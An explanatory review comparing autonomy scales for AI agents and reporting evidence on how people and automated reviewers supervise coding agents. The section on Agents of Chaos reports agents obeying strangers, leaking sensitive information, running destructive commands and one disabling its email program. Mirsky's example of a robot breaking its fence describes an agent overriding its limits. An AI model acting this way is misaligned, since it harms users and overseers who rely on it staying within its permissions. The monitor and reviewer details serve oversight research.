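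At Level 3 the agent leads and the user acts as a consultant. The agent still shows the user a plan, but the user can change it only by asking. For example, if the user asks to see the research questions before any data analysis, the agent rewrites the plan. As it works, the agent asks the user which areas deserve a closer look and whether its sources are reliable. The user can pause the agent and request changes but may have no way to take over, so the agent needs a better way to collect the user's opinions than a yes-or-no button.

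At Level 4 the user is an approver. Before the agent starts, she lists the actions that need her approval, such as anything behind a login screen. The agent shows her its plan without asking for comments and chooses the datasets itself. It comes back to her only when it needs a password, can't fix a failure or is about to take a consequential action. Near the end it proposes a casual, bullet-pointed report and asks her to confirm the format, whereas a Level 3 agent might have asked what she wanted from the report.

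At Level 5 the user is an observer. The agent does everything, including resolving obstacles on its own. The user can read a log of its activity but can control it only with an emergency off switch. Feng and colleagues think the risks of this level may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, where mistakes can't affect the outside world, and for material so complex that a person's interventions would make the result worse.

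Level 5 does not quite match "human out of the loop" because a user with a log and an off switch is at Level 5 whether she is watching the agent (on the loop) or not (out of the loop). Some agents also fall between Levels 4 and 5. They run for hours without needing anybody but still accept new instructions from the user, so they require less involvement than Level 4 and allow more than Level 5.

Feng and colleagues also classified real products, using the versions available in June 2025. They placed Microsoft Copilot at Level 1, OpenAI's Operator at Level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at Level 3 and the coding agent Devin at Level 4. For agents whose level is unclear, they propose a test that starts with no user involvement and adds a little more in each round until the agent succeeds. A low level on this test could mean that the designers made the agent ask for help or that it wasn't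 good enough to manage alone, although the scale is supposed to distinguish between the two.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting an organisation's agents into risk tiers, adopts the five roles as its measure of autonomy and calls for stricter governance at higher levels.

### The AI's role

An earlier scale describes the same relationship from the other side. In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, proposed a way to grade progress towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Their main table ranks systems by performance and breadth. A second table has six levels of autonomy, based on the part the AI plays:

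| Level | Role of the AI | Example from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None: a person does everything | Sketching with a pencil |
| 1 | Tool for minor sub-tasks | A grammar checker |
| 2 | Consultant, when a person calls on it | Summarising a set of documents |
| 3 | Collaborator on equal terms | Training against a chess program |
| 4 | Expert that leads, with a person guiding it or doing sub-tasks | Advancing scientific discovery |
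| 5 | Agent that is fully autonomous | A personal assistant, not yet available |

The names "consultant" and "collaborator" are easy to confuse with those in Feng and colleagues' levels. This scale places consultant below collaborator because the person consults the AI, while Feng and colleagues place it above because the AI consults the person.

Morris and colleagues expected more capable models to "unlock" higher levels of autonomy. They thought a Level 5 system would probably have to match the top 1% of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. But they said designers need not choose the highest level a model makes possible. Even if fully self-driving cars were common, someone learning to drive would still want a car with no automation. Feng and colleagues later took a similar view, treating autonomy as a design decision. The two scales differ at Level 5, where only Morris and colleagues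 assume that the agent acts as people intend without continuous oversight and knows when to consult them. An unreliable agent that nobody can correct would still be at Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), which tries to measure self-directed behaviour in AI systems, criticises the 2023 levels for describing how people choose to deploy a system rather than the system's own capacity for self-direction. This objection is fair in research on whether software develops its own aims. For a company deciding how to run an agent, however, the focus on deployment is more of an advantage, because deployment is the part the company can change.

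### Control of the program

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) presents a five-level scale adapted from earlier work. The levels depend on how much of a program's execution the model determines, rather than on the conversation between user and agent.

The refund agent could be built at any of these five levels. At the lowest, the shop's software has the model summarize an email and displays the summary, which doesn't affect what the program does next. At the second level, the model is a router that chooses between paths programmers have written, such as one for refunds and one for delivery questions. At the third, it chooses a tool and the values to put in, such as the payment tool and $40. At the fourth, it also decides whether to continue, so it can look up the order, check the policy and keep going until the case is finished. The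 loop that makes the system an agent first appears at this level. At the top level, the model writes new code and runs it. If told to compensate everyone who bought from a faulty batch of lamps, it could write a script to find the orders and pay the customers, even if nobody at the shop had built a tool for that.

An engineer could assign most of these levels by reading the program. Feng and colleagues see this as a drawback because inspecting the program doesn't capture how an agent and its user interact. Mitchell and colleagues' scale doesn't take approval into account, so the refund agent would still be at the top level, "fully autonomous", even if a clerk had to approve every script before it ran.

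Elsewhere in the paper, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints". An agent whose scripts can run only in an isolated environment, with no connection to the payment system, meets the first definition but not the second. Since they argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, the first definition would rule out ordinary coding agents, while the second would rule out only those without enforced limits.

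### Levels borrowed from driving

Several scales start from SAE's six levels of driving automation. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts them to agents in general as levels A.0 to A.5, and also grades agents on efficacy, goal complexity and generality. It replaces SAE's driver with a principal, the person or group the agent acts for. At A.1 the system does a single task automatically. At A.2 it does several, and the principal must stay ready to take control. At A.3 it does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it does everything in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees what happens outside them. At A.5 it needs no oversight.

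They rated ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2, the Go-playing program AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3, and Waymo's driverless car at A.4. All four systems are now old. The driving analogy fits ChatGPT-3.5 poorly, because a chatbot without tools has no controls for anyone to take over. It is also less exact at A.4, because an SAE Level 4 car has to reach a safe stop by itself when it leaves its domain, whereas the principal of an A.4 agent deals with whatever happens outside its domain.

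The scale in Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) is closer to the idea of fallback. A Level 2 agent carries out well-defined sub-tasks, like a robotic vacuum that cleans a room but needs help with a new obstacle. A Level 3 agent must also decide when to hand control back. Her example is a robot that stitches a wound and calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. A Level 4 agent works continuously while people keep the power to override it, and a Level 5 agent has full autonomy in all conditions.

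At Level 3 of Mirsky's scale, an agent must monitor its own limits and start the handover when a task exceeds them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents that send email, manage files and run commands on a computer, places its agents at Level 2. They could do a lot unaided, but they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence, and getting stuck and waiting was not enough. Developers can't give an agent this ability by changing a setting, and Feng and colleagues would count it as capability. An agent can therefore fall short of Level 3 even if its user is barely involved.

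Mirsky built the scale to describe when an agent should disobey. A guide dog refuses an order to cross in front of a car, and she wants artificial teammates to make similar judgements. In one of her examples, a Level 4 warehouse robot might break through the fence around its work area to carry explosives away from a fire. A company probably wouldn't welcome this unless it had approved the exception beforehand, because the robot could be wrong about what counts as an emergency.

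Scales that borrow SAE's numbers don't always keep their meaning. *A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies levels 0 to 5 to agents that manage and analyse data. At its Level 3, the agent designs and runs the whole process while people supervise it, whereas SAE's Level 3 doesn't require anyone to supervise. At Level 4, the agent works without supervision and must find problems worth investigating, and at Level 5 it must invent new methods. The last step measures originality more than independence, because an agent could work alone with standard methods and never reach Level 5.

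### Permission and ability

Most of these scales give an agent one level. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, 2026) gives it two, one for what the organisation allows (A1 to A5) and one for what the system can do (C1 to C5). The paper compares this to employment, where a person may be able to do something and still have to ask first.

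| Level | Allowed autonomy (A) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does one bounded task when a person calls on it | Recognises patterns and returns results |
| 2 | Gives advice, and people carry it out | Reasons well enough to help with decisions |
| 3 | Carries out multi-step work under supervision | Plans and uses tools to complete a task people have defined |
| 4 | Pursues a goal within fixed constraints, with nobody overseeing each step | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal |
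| 5 | Makes decisions within policies people have set in advance | Runs and adapts a whole operation |

The most important boundary is between A3 and A4. At A3, each action must be approved by a person, be reversible, or have safeguards that limit the damage. At A4, the agent may take irreversible actions that nobody has individually approved, so people have to get the goals and constraints right beforehand. Zheng and colleagues treat a coding agent's change to a source-control repository, which keeps earlier versions, as reversible, and a command to an industrial chemical process as irreversible.

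A flowchart links the two scales. The assessor first rates the system's capability, which caps its autonomy, so a C3 system can go no higher than A3. The assessor then judges whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, how easily people could undo it and who would answer for a failure. ExxonMobil uses its existing risk questionnaire for this. If the risk is too high, the allowed level must come down, as far as A1 if necessary. If even A1 is too risky, the team must redesign the system before using it.

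ExxonMobil has applied the method to two systems. The first finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Its several specialised agents are each rated C3, but together they can carry out a request to "find and fix data gaps" from detection through diagnosis to repair, so the assessors rated the whole system C4. They allow it only A3 because a careless repair could corrupt other systems that use the data. The second answers engineers' questions about oil wells, drawing on about 20,000 field reports a year. It has C3 capability and A2 permission, which means it only advises. Its answers are hard to check against an independent record, and installing wrongly sized equipment in a well cannot be undone.

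Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3. Their two cases show that assessors can use the method and that it leads to different decisions for different systems. The cases don't test whether the method prevents accidents, which would require a comparison with similar systems assessed another way.

The ceiling is the most debatable part. Feng and colleagues' unsupervised background calculator seems a reasonable use of a weak system. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a tight scope, but their table restricts a C1 system to A1, where it acts only when a person calls on it. Judging capability against the particular task could reconcile the two positions, because the calculator would then count as fully capable.

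### Industry lists

Companies have also produced shorter lists with practical controls attached. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* (Reavis, 2026), by the head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, offers six levels for discussion. At Level 0, the AI only provides information. At Level 1, a person approves each action, and at Level 2, a person approves a whole plan. At Level 3, the agent acts freely within boundaries and asks when it reaches one. At Level 4, people only monitor the agent, and at Level 5, it can set its own goals. Reavis considers Level 5 unsuitable for companies today.

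The research firm Gartner published a four-level scale in May 2026, described by IT-Online. An agent may observe at the first level, advise at the second, act only if a person approves every action at the third, and act autonomously within guardrails at the fourth.

### One coding agent on every scale

Suppose the online shop also uses a coding agent to maintain its website, and a developer asks it to fix a fault in the checkout. The agent works unattended on a copy of the site's code in an isolated environment. It edits files, writes tests, runs them and tries again until they pass, without asking for comments on its plan. It cannot publish the fix to the live site until the developer approves it.

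The table applies each scale's published definitions to this imaginary agent. It leaves out the data-agent scale, which covers a different kind of work.

| Scale | Range | Rating | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 1 to 5 | 4, approver | The developer is needed only for a consequential action |
| Morris and colleagues | 0 to 5 | 4, expert | The agent leads and a person does a small part |
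| Mitchell and colleagues | Five levels | Top, fully autonomous | The model writes new code and runs it |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.0 to A.5 | A.3 | A person makes the critical decision |
| Mirsky | 0 to 5 | 2 | A fixed rule triggers the handover, not the agent's judgement |
| Zheng and colleagues | 1 to 5 on each scale | A3 allowed, C4 capable | Edits are reversible, publishing needs approval, and the agent can work from a goal |
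| Reavis | 0 to 5 | 3 | The agent is free within a boundary and must ask at its edge |
| Gartner | 1 to 4 | 4 for editing, 3 for publishing | Approval covers one action only |

Some of these ratings are open to argument. Morris and colleagues gave programming with a code-generating model as an example of Level 2, but they were thinking of the tools of 2023, which wrote code only when a person asked. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the agent could be rated A.4 if the isolated environment is treated as its whole world. Zheng and colleagues describe A3 as "eyes on". Nobody watches this agent while it edits, but it qualifies because the developer can discard the edits.

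The biggest disagreement is between Mitchell and colleagues, who would put the agent at the top, and Mirsky, who would put it at Level 2. The reason becomes clearer if the shop changes one thing about the agent at a time.

If the shop drops the approval rule and lets the agent publish, the agent's rating rises to A4 on Zheng and colleagues' scale and to Level 4 on Reavis's. Gartner's split rating becomes a single rating of 4. The rating stays the same on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, where the agent was already at the top level, and on Mirsky's, because the agent is no better at recognising its limits. It would probably also stay at 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, as long as the agent still turned to the developer when stuck.

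If the shop keeps the approval rule but restricts the agent to ready-made changes, such as swapping a picture or correcting a price, only the agent's rating on Mitchell and colleagues' scale must fall, because the model no longer writes code. The developer's role stays the same. If a better model notices that the checkout fault involves bank rules it doesn't understand and hands the job over, the agent reaches Level 3 on Mirsky's scale. This last change may be the safest of the three, but it makes no difference on most of the other scales.

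The remaining disagreements come from assigning a single level to the whole agent. Editing and publishing carry different risks, and the shop has given the agent different permissions for each. Gartner's definitions fit each action but not the agent as a whole. Reavis also asks whether a system could be at Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others without making the framework unwieldy, but leaves the question open.

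Until people agree on one scale, a level number alone can mislead. If the shop's contract with a software supplier says that the coding agent "operates at Level 3", a reader using Gartner's list will expect a person to approve every action, while a reader using Reavis's will expect the agent to act alone until it reaches a boundary.

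## Can one number describe an agent's autonomy?

Engineers debated whether it made sense to rate machines by level long before anyone disagreed about how to rate a coding agent. The dispute started with a scale for undersea robots in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines.

### Ten levels for work on the seabed

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed ways to control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and no robot could yet handle one-off seabed jobs alone, so every practical option combined a human operator with a computer. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

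The table lists seven of the ten levels, in the condensed form that later papers made familiar, and shows how each applies to the online shop's refund agent.

| Level | What the computer does | A $40 refund for the broken lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The clerk works out the refund herself |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "$40 refund due" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The agent pays when the clerk clicks "approve" |
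| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The agent pays after ten minutes unless the clerk objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The agent pays and notifies the clerk |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The agent pays, and the clerk can look it up |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The agent pays, and the clerk has no say |

At Level 2 the computer offers the person a full list of options, and at Level 3 it offers a shortened list. At Level 9 it decides whether to tell anyone what it has done.

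This ten-step scale is finer than the division into in, on and out of the loop. A clerk is on the loop at both Level 6 and Level 7, but she can stop the money leaving at Level 6 and can only try to get it back at Level 7. But the ten steps don't all measure the same thing. Levels 1 to 4 differ in how much advice the computer gives, Levels 5 and 6 in how it gets consent, and Levels 7 to 10 mainly in what it tells people afterwards. The scale also leaves out what is at stake, so an agent that pays $5,000 refunds and an agent that sends delivery dates could both be at Level 8.

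Critics later complained that the scale gave designers no guidance. Sheridan replies in the book that the scale in the 1978 report was never meant to. In 2000 he wrote that he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels.

### Four functions, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided a system's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can set each one separately, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic.

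In the lamp example, gathering means reading the email and finding the order. Analysing means working out that one lamp of four is broken and that the returns policy covers it. Deciding means choosing a $40 refund over a replacement, and acting means instructing the payment system and writing to the customer. A shop could automate only the gathering, with a tool that pulls up every relevant record, or only the acting, with a script that pays whatever sum a clerk types in. A single autonomy score might well put both tools near the middle of the scale, even though the search tool does harm by missing a record and the script does harm by sending money to the wrong account.

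Parasuraman and colleagues intended the model to help designers. After choosing a provisional level for each function, the designer asks how it will affect the people still working with the system, including their mental workload, their awareness of the situation, their complacency and their loss of skill through lack of practice. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong decision would do, and adjusts the levels.

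The split also shows where an error enters. If the refund agent proposes $160 instead of $40, the mistake is in its analysis. The shop may keep the decision at Level 5, so that a clerk approves every payment. She can spot the mistake if her screen shows the customer's email beside the proposed sum, but if it shows only "Refund $160, item damaged", she has nothing to check the sum against. The decision is at Level 5 in both cases, but she has much more control over the outcome when she can see the email.

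Levels can change over time as well. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley presents automation design as a grid, with functions such as object recognition and targeting down one side and five levels of autonomy across the top, and adds that the level for a given task can change as needed. An agent's independence can also change without anyone choosing it. When the shop's clerk goes home at six in the evening, the refund agent keeps sending its notifications, so it is still at Level 7, but nobody is supervising it.

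### The case for dropping levels

In 2012, a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the military's many studies of levels of autonomy and recommended that the Department of Defense stop using the levels. It had two main complaints. Levels imply that a vehicle operates at one level for a whole mission, but one function may need a person's approval while another runs by itself. And when programme managers treated the levels as a roadmap, they concentrated on the machine and neglected the people working with it. The task force thought this produced vehicles with particular automatic functions that coped badly with surprises.

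Its proposed replacement examines how work is divided among the vehicle's operator, the team leader and the mission commander, how that division changes between mission phases, and which trade-offs the design makes. For example, a planner tuned to give the best answer in familiar situations may become brittle in unfamiliar ones. These are better questions than "what level is it?", but they don't produce a grade, so they would be little help to an official who has to compare 30 drones on one page.

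Bradshaw and colleagues (2013) list seven myths about autonomous systems. The first two are that autonomy has a single dimension and that levels of autonomy give a sound scientific basis for planning development. The paper distinguishes self-sufficiency, the ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A planetary rover could be very self-sufficient and still do only what its controllers order. This distinction resembles the one between capability and authority, and it explains why Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil needed two scales.

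Some organisations tried levels of automation and gave them up. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 2013 report on how airlines use cockpit automation. Several airlines had begun with rigid levels in a simple hierarchy, then found that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and flight management computer separately and in different combinations, and nobody could say which combination was "higher". The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 oil industry workshop on automated drilling, a speaker whose technical group had spent five or six meetings on the levels asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody said yes.

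### Do levels predict anything?

Levels of automation are useful if they predict how people perform. The main evidence that they do is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments. On average, more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people worse at taking over when the automation failed.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study control rooms, found that only four of those 18 experiments used anyone other than students. They listed these four alongside their own experiment, then unpublished, in which licensed nuclear operators worked through complex scenarios in a full-scale simulator. For each study they gave a rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance of the main task in normal running, where 1 means that performance rose in step with automation, −1 that it fell in step, and 0 that there was no relationship.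 The correlation was 1 for airline pilots and −0.816 for military personnel routing simulated drones outside their own speciality. It was 0 for air traffic controllers, for active-duty military personnel in a futuristic scenario, and for the nuclear operators. Theory predicts that automation will reduce operators' awareness of the situation, but the nuclear operators' awareness improved as more of their procedures became automatic, and the effect was large.

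This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict how professionals will behave, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The method ranks two designs as different only if the difference is statistically significant, so a study with few participants can score 0 even when automation mattered. Small studies are a particular risk here because busy specialists are hard to recruit. Jamieson and Skraaning themselves have doubts about the ranking method. The five studies produced three zeros, a plus and a minus, which could mean that levels predict nothing in complex work or that nobody has yet run experiments large enough to tell.

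They are skeptical of the concept of levels. Predicting how people will perform at each level requires large amounts of data specific to each new design, and in 1985 an engineer named Price warned that such data did not exist and probably never would. They concede that levels may give valid predictions for simple work, such as laboratory tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

Defenders of levels make modest claims for them. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, whose paper opened a journal's special issue on the subject. Kaber admitted that individual experiments gave inconsistent results, and that levels matter little to designers if they can't be connected to observed performance. He still wanted to keep them because they are handy and designers have no good substitute,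 and he proposed making them more detailed. He also cited SAE's adoption of levels for driving as evidence that practitioners find them useful. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that after 65 years more detail was unlikely to help, and that critics may reject a theory without offering another.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can answer some of Kaber's concerns. The model he defends partly restores a single number, the "degree of automation," which rises when a designer automates any function more fully or extends automation further along the chain from gathering information to acting. The meta-analysis used this measure only to rank the designs within each experiment from less to more automated. The measure can support the claim that one version of a refund agent is more automated than another,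 but it cannot give either version a score that is comparable across companies.

A designer can therefore treat the average as a warning about the general trend, but how far to trust it probably depends on the work. Approving refunds is repetitive and quickly learned, so it is closer to the laboratory tasks than to running a reactor. Supervising several coding agents at once is more like running a reactor, and the averages may be a poor guide to it.

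### Profiles in place of levels

AI agents add a difficulty that undersea robots did not have, because the same model can run with very different tools and in very different places. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore grade three other properties separately from autonomy. Efficacy is an agent's power to change its surroundings, and depends on both how much it can do and where it does it. Goal complexity runs from pursuing one simple aim to balancing many subgoals, and at the top to generating new goals. Generality runs from a single task, such as one board game, to everything people do with their minds. Here are their grades, each from 0 to 5, for the four systems whose autonomy they rated in 2025:

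| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy grade but are two grades apart on efficacy, goal complexity and generality. An error by AlphaGo could lose a game of Go, while an error by Claude, which could operate a computer, might delete somebody's files. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link each property to a different part of oversight. Autonomy affects how closely someone needs to monitor the system, efficacy how strict the safety measures should be, goal complexity how hard it is to check that the agent pursued the right goal, and generality whether rules for one industry will be enough.

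Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy grade has the same problem as a single autonomy number, on a smaller scale. An agent can earn a 3 by having slight power over the physical world, substantial power that it exercises through people, or nearly complete control of a simulation. These carry quite different risks, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grades only as a rough guide. The refund agent also doesn't fit the categories very well, because it pays customers without going through a human intermediary or moving a physical object.

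Researchers disagree about which properties belong in a profile. Lassiter and Bent also treat autonomy as one dimension among several, but their other four are interaction with the environment, learning and adaptation, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time. Jamieson and Skraaning warned that if researchers keep adding scales for every function and circumstance, they may end up with an accurate description of each system but no general lessons to apply to the next one.

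### Level 2 with the run of the machine

*Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study of six agents in early 2026, shows what can go wrong without a profile. The agents ran on isolated virtual machines that were always on. They had email accounts and a chat server, and they could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights. They could also edit the files containing their own operating instructions. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them, some as ordinary users and some trying to break them.

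The agents' Level 2 rating on Mirsky's scale reflects their failure to recognise their own limits. They also showed little initiative. Scheduling software prompted them every 30 minutes to look for work, but they very rarely pursued a goal on their own in response, and one kept asking for detailed instructions after its owner had told it to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduler may partly explain this, but the pattern continued after an upgrade fixed some of the faults.

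Meanwhile the agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive commands. One agent, asked to keep a secret, had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. The researchers were looking for failures, so their 11 case studies show what such agents can do, but not how often they do it.

In Feng and colleagues' terms, these agents had a great deal of agency but little autonomy. A manager told only that they were "Level 2" might assume they had limited powers and were closely supervised, when they were rated low because they lacked judgement. Their poor judgement is a reason to give them fewer powers, but the manager could easily take the low rating to mean they need fewer precautions.

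### A profile of the refund agent

The shop can describe its agent by function and by type of request. Suppose 1,000 emails arrive each day. The numbers in the "Decides" column are Sheridan and Verplank's levels.

| Request | Emails a day | Gathers | Analyses | Decides | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a delivery date | 600 | Agent | Agent | Agent, which reports only if asked (8) | Agent |
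| Refund up to $100 | 380 | Agent | Agent | Agent, which then notifies the clerk (7) | Agent |
| Refund from $100 to $200 | 19 | Agent | Agent | Clerk approves the agent's proposal (5) | Agent |
| Broken lamp that cut a customer | 1 | Agent | Clerk | Clerk (1) | Clerk |

An insurer now asks for the agent's level. Reporting the highest level, 8, would suggest that nobody keeps track of refunds, while reporting the lowest, 1, would suggest that the agent does nothing. The average across all 1,000 emails is about 7.6, but an average of levels means very little because the scale only ranks them. The step from 4 to 5, where the agent starts to move money, may not be the same size as the step from 7 to 8.

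Suppose a rival shop's agent handles every request at Level 7, including injuries. It writes to the customer with the cut hand, offers her $40 and then notifies a clerk. Its average level is 7, so by that number alone it looks like the more cautious of the two agents.

The average hides the one email in a thousand that could end in a lawsuit. The table includes it, but the agent has to notice the injury, and no cell records that condition. If the agent misses the cut hand in the fourth paragraph and files the email as an ordinary broken lamp, it will still handle the case at Level 7. Mirsky requires this ability to notice problems at Level 3, and the agents in *Agents of Chaos* lacked it. The shop would have to test for it separately, perhaps by sending the agent a few hundred old complaints with injuries buried in them.

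### Where a single number will do

A single number describes autonomy best when it covers one task under stated conditions. A metro line at Grade of Automation (GoA) 4 does the same job all day on closed track, and SAE grades a single driving feature, not the whole car. "Level 5 for refunds from $100 to $200" is just as clear, as long as both sides use the same scale.

A single number can also serve as a ceiling. If the shop rules that no agent may go above Level 5 for payments over $100, the rule applies to each payment separately, so no averaging is needed. ExxonMobil uses its levels this way to cap what a system may do. The same engineers might find a level useless for designing the software, as the drilling specialists did in 2014, because they can't tell from a cap which function to automate or what the clerk should see on her screen.

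A rough figure does little harm in casual conversation, or in a comparison of many similar agents where only the general trend matters. It can do more harm in contracts, insurance and safety approvals, which depend more on the worst thing an agent may do unsupervised than on what it usually does. An insurer who insists on one number could ask for the highest level at which the agent can spend money or make a promise to a customer. Both shops would answer 7, and the insurer would still have to ask whether that level applies to a $40 lamp or an injured hand.

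## How do people supervise agents, and does it work?

The online shop requires a clerk to approve every refund from $100 to $200, but this protects the shop only if she reads what she approves. Most of the recent evidence on whether people read what they approve comes from coding agents, whose makers can count every click on "approve" and offer several kinds of supervision within one product.

### Where a person can step in

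Suppose the shop's developer asks the coding agent to repair the checkout. The strictest form of supervision is a permission prompt before each action. The agent shows her the proposed command and waits for her approval. The prompt usually shows only the text of the command, so she has to work out its effect herself.

Plan approval replaces many small decisions with one larger one. The agent reads the code, writes down what it intends to change, and edits nothing until the user agrees. The user approves the plan, but not necessarily each step that carries it out.

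She can also decide in advance, with an allow-list of commands the agent may run without asking, such as the one that runs the shop's tests, and a deny-list of commands it may never run. An instruction typed into the conversation is less reliable. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, the automated reviewer will block a push if the user has written "don't push". But the reviewer looks for that instruction in the conversation each time, so the restriction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation.

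Developers are "on the loop" when they watch an agent's output and intervene when needed. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 57% said they supervised their agent this way. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%). Only 34% intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching may work better for catching misunderstandings, which unfold over many steps, than for stopping destructive commands, since a deletion can finish before anyone has read the command.

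An automated reviewer answers approval prompts in the user's place. This separate model compares each proposed action with the user's request and a list of harmful effects, then allows or blocks it. Whether the user is on the loop or out of the loop depends on whether she is watching.

Finally, the developer can let the agent work alone and review the result, as in ordinary code review. But 69% of the developers in the survey agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with agents. Reviewing only the result also misses what the agent did along the way. If the agent opened a file of passwords while fixing the checkout, the finished code might not show it, and only 20% of the developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

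### Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both let the user choose among these arrangements. The matches between their settings in the table are approximate because the two products divide the work differently.

| Who checks the agent's actions | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| A person, before any file changes | Plan | Read-only |
| A person, for most edits, commands and network access | Manual | Formerly the "untrusted" policy |
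| A person, when the agent goes beyond routine work in the project | Accept edits | Workspace-write, with approval on request |
| A reviewer model | Auto | Auto-review |
| Nobody, but the agent stays within preset limits | Don't ask | Sandbox, with approvals set to "never" |
| Nobody, and most limits are off | Bypass permissions | Full access |

Inventive HQ's vendor guide *How to configure sandbox modes* reports that OpenAI has retired the "untrusted" setting, which asked the user before running any command outside a trusted set.

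Codex relies first on a sandbox, which limits the files and networks a command can reach. By default, the agent can edit the project and run routine commands, but it has no network access unless the user enables it (OpenAI, *Agent approvals & security*). Only requests to cross the sandbox boundary need approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and an automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Of the seven it denied, the agent found a safer route for four and asked the user about three.

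Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project freely but sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands, to the reviewer. Users can combine this mode with a sandbox, which is a separate control.

The two reviewers also receive different evidence. Claude Code's own requests to the reviewer leave out the results of the agent's tool calls, so text on a malicious web page cannot reach the reviewer directly. Codex's reviewer typically receives tool outputs, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. These give it more context for its judgement but can also expose it to hostile text.

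Claude Code and Codex both limit how often an agent can keep trying after a refusal. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. If a Claude Code run has no user to ask, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent carries on.

Anthropic handles a few deletions separately. If the agent tries to erase the user's home directory in auto mode, the terminal shows a prompt for two minutes and then refuses the command if nobody responds. At Sheridan and Verplank's Level 6, by contrast, the computer acts unless someone objects in time.

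### Approving almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) has the fullest published figures on how people use these controls. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. An earlier Anthropic figure put the approval rate for prompts at about 93%, as cited in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026).

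A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If the refund agent makes eight mistakes in 400 refunds, a perfect clerk will approve 98% of them, and a clerk who never looks will approve 100%. OpenAI's automated reviewer does not get tired, yet it approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The gap in approval rates between prompts and plans is also hard to interpret, because a user might reject a safe plan just because she prefers a different approach.

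Anthropic ran an experiment to test whether people notice dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and did not tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked it in 937 of the 1,053 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

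Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode had allowed. Neither blocked the remaining 110. Using these testers as a second check after auto mode would have added less than one percentage point to the share of commands caught.

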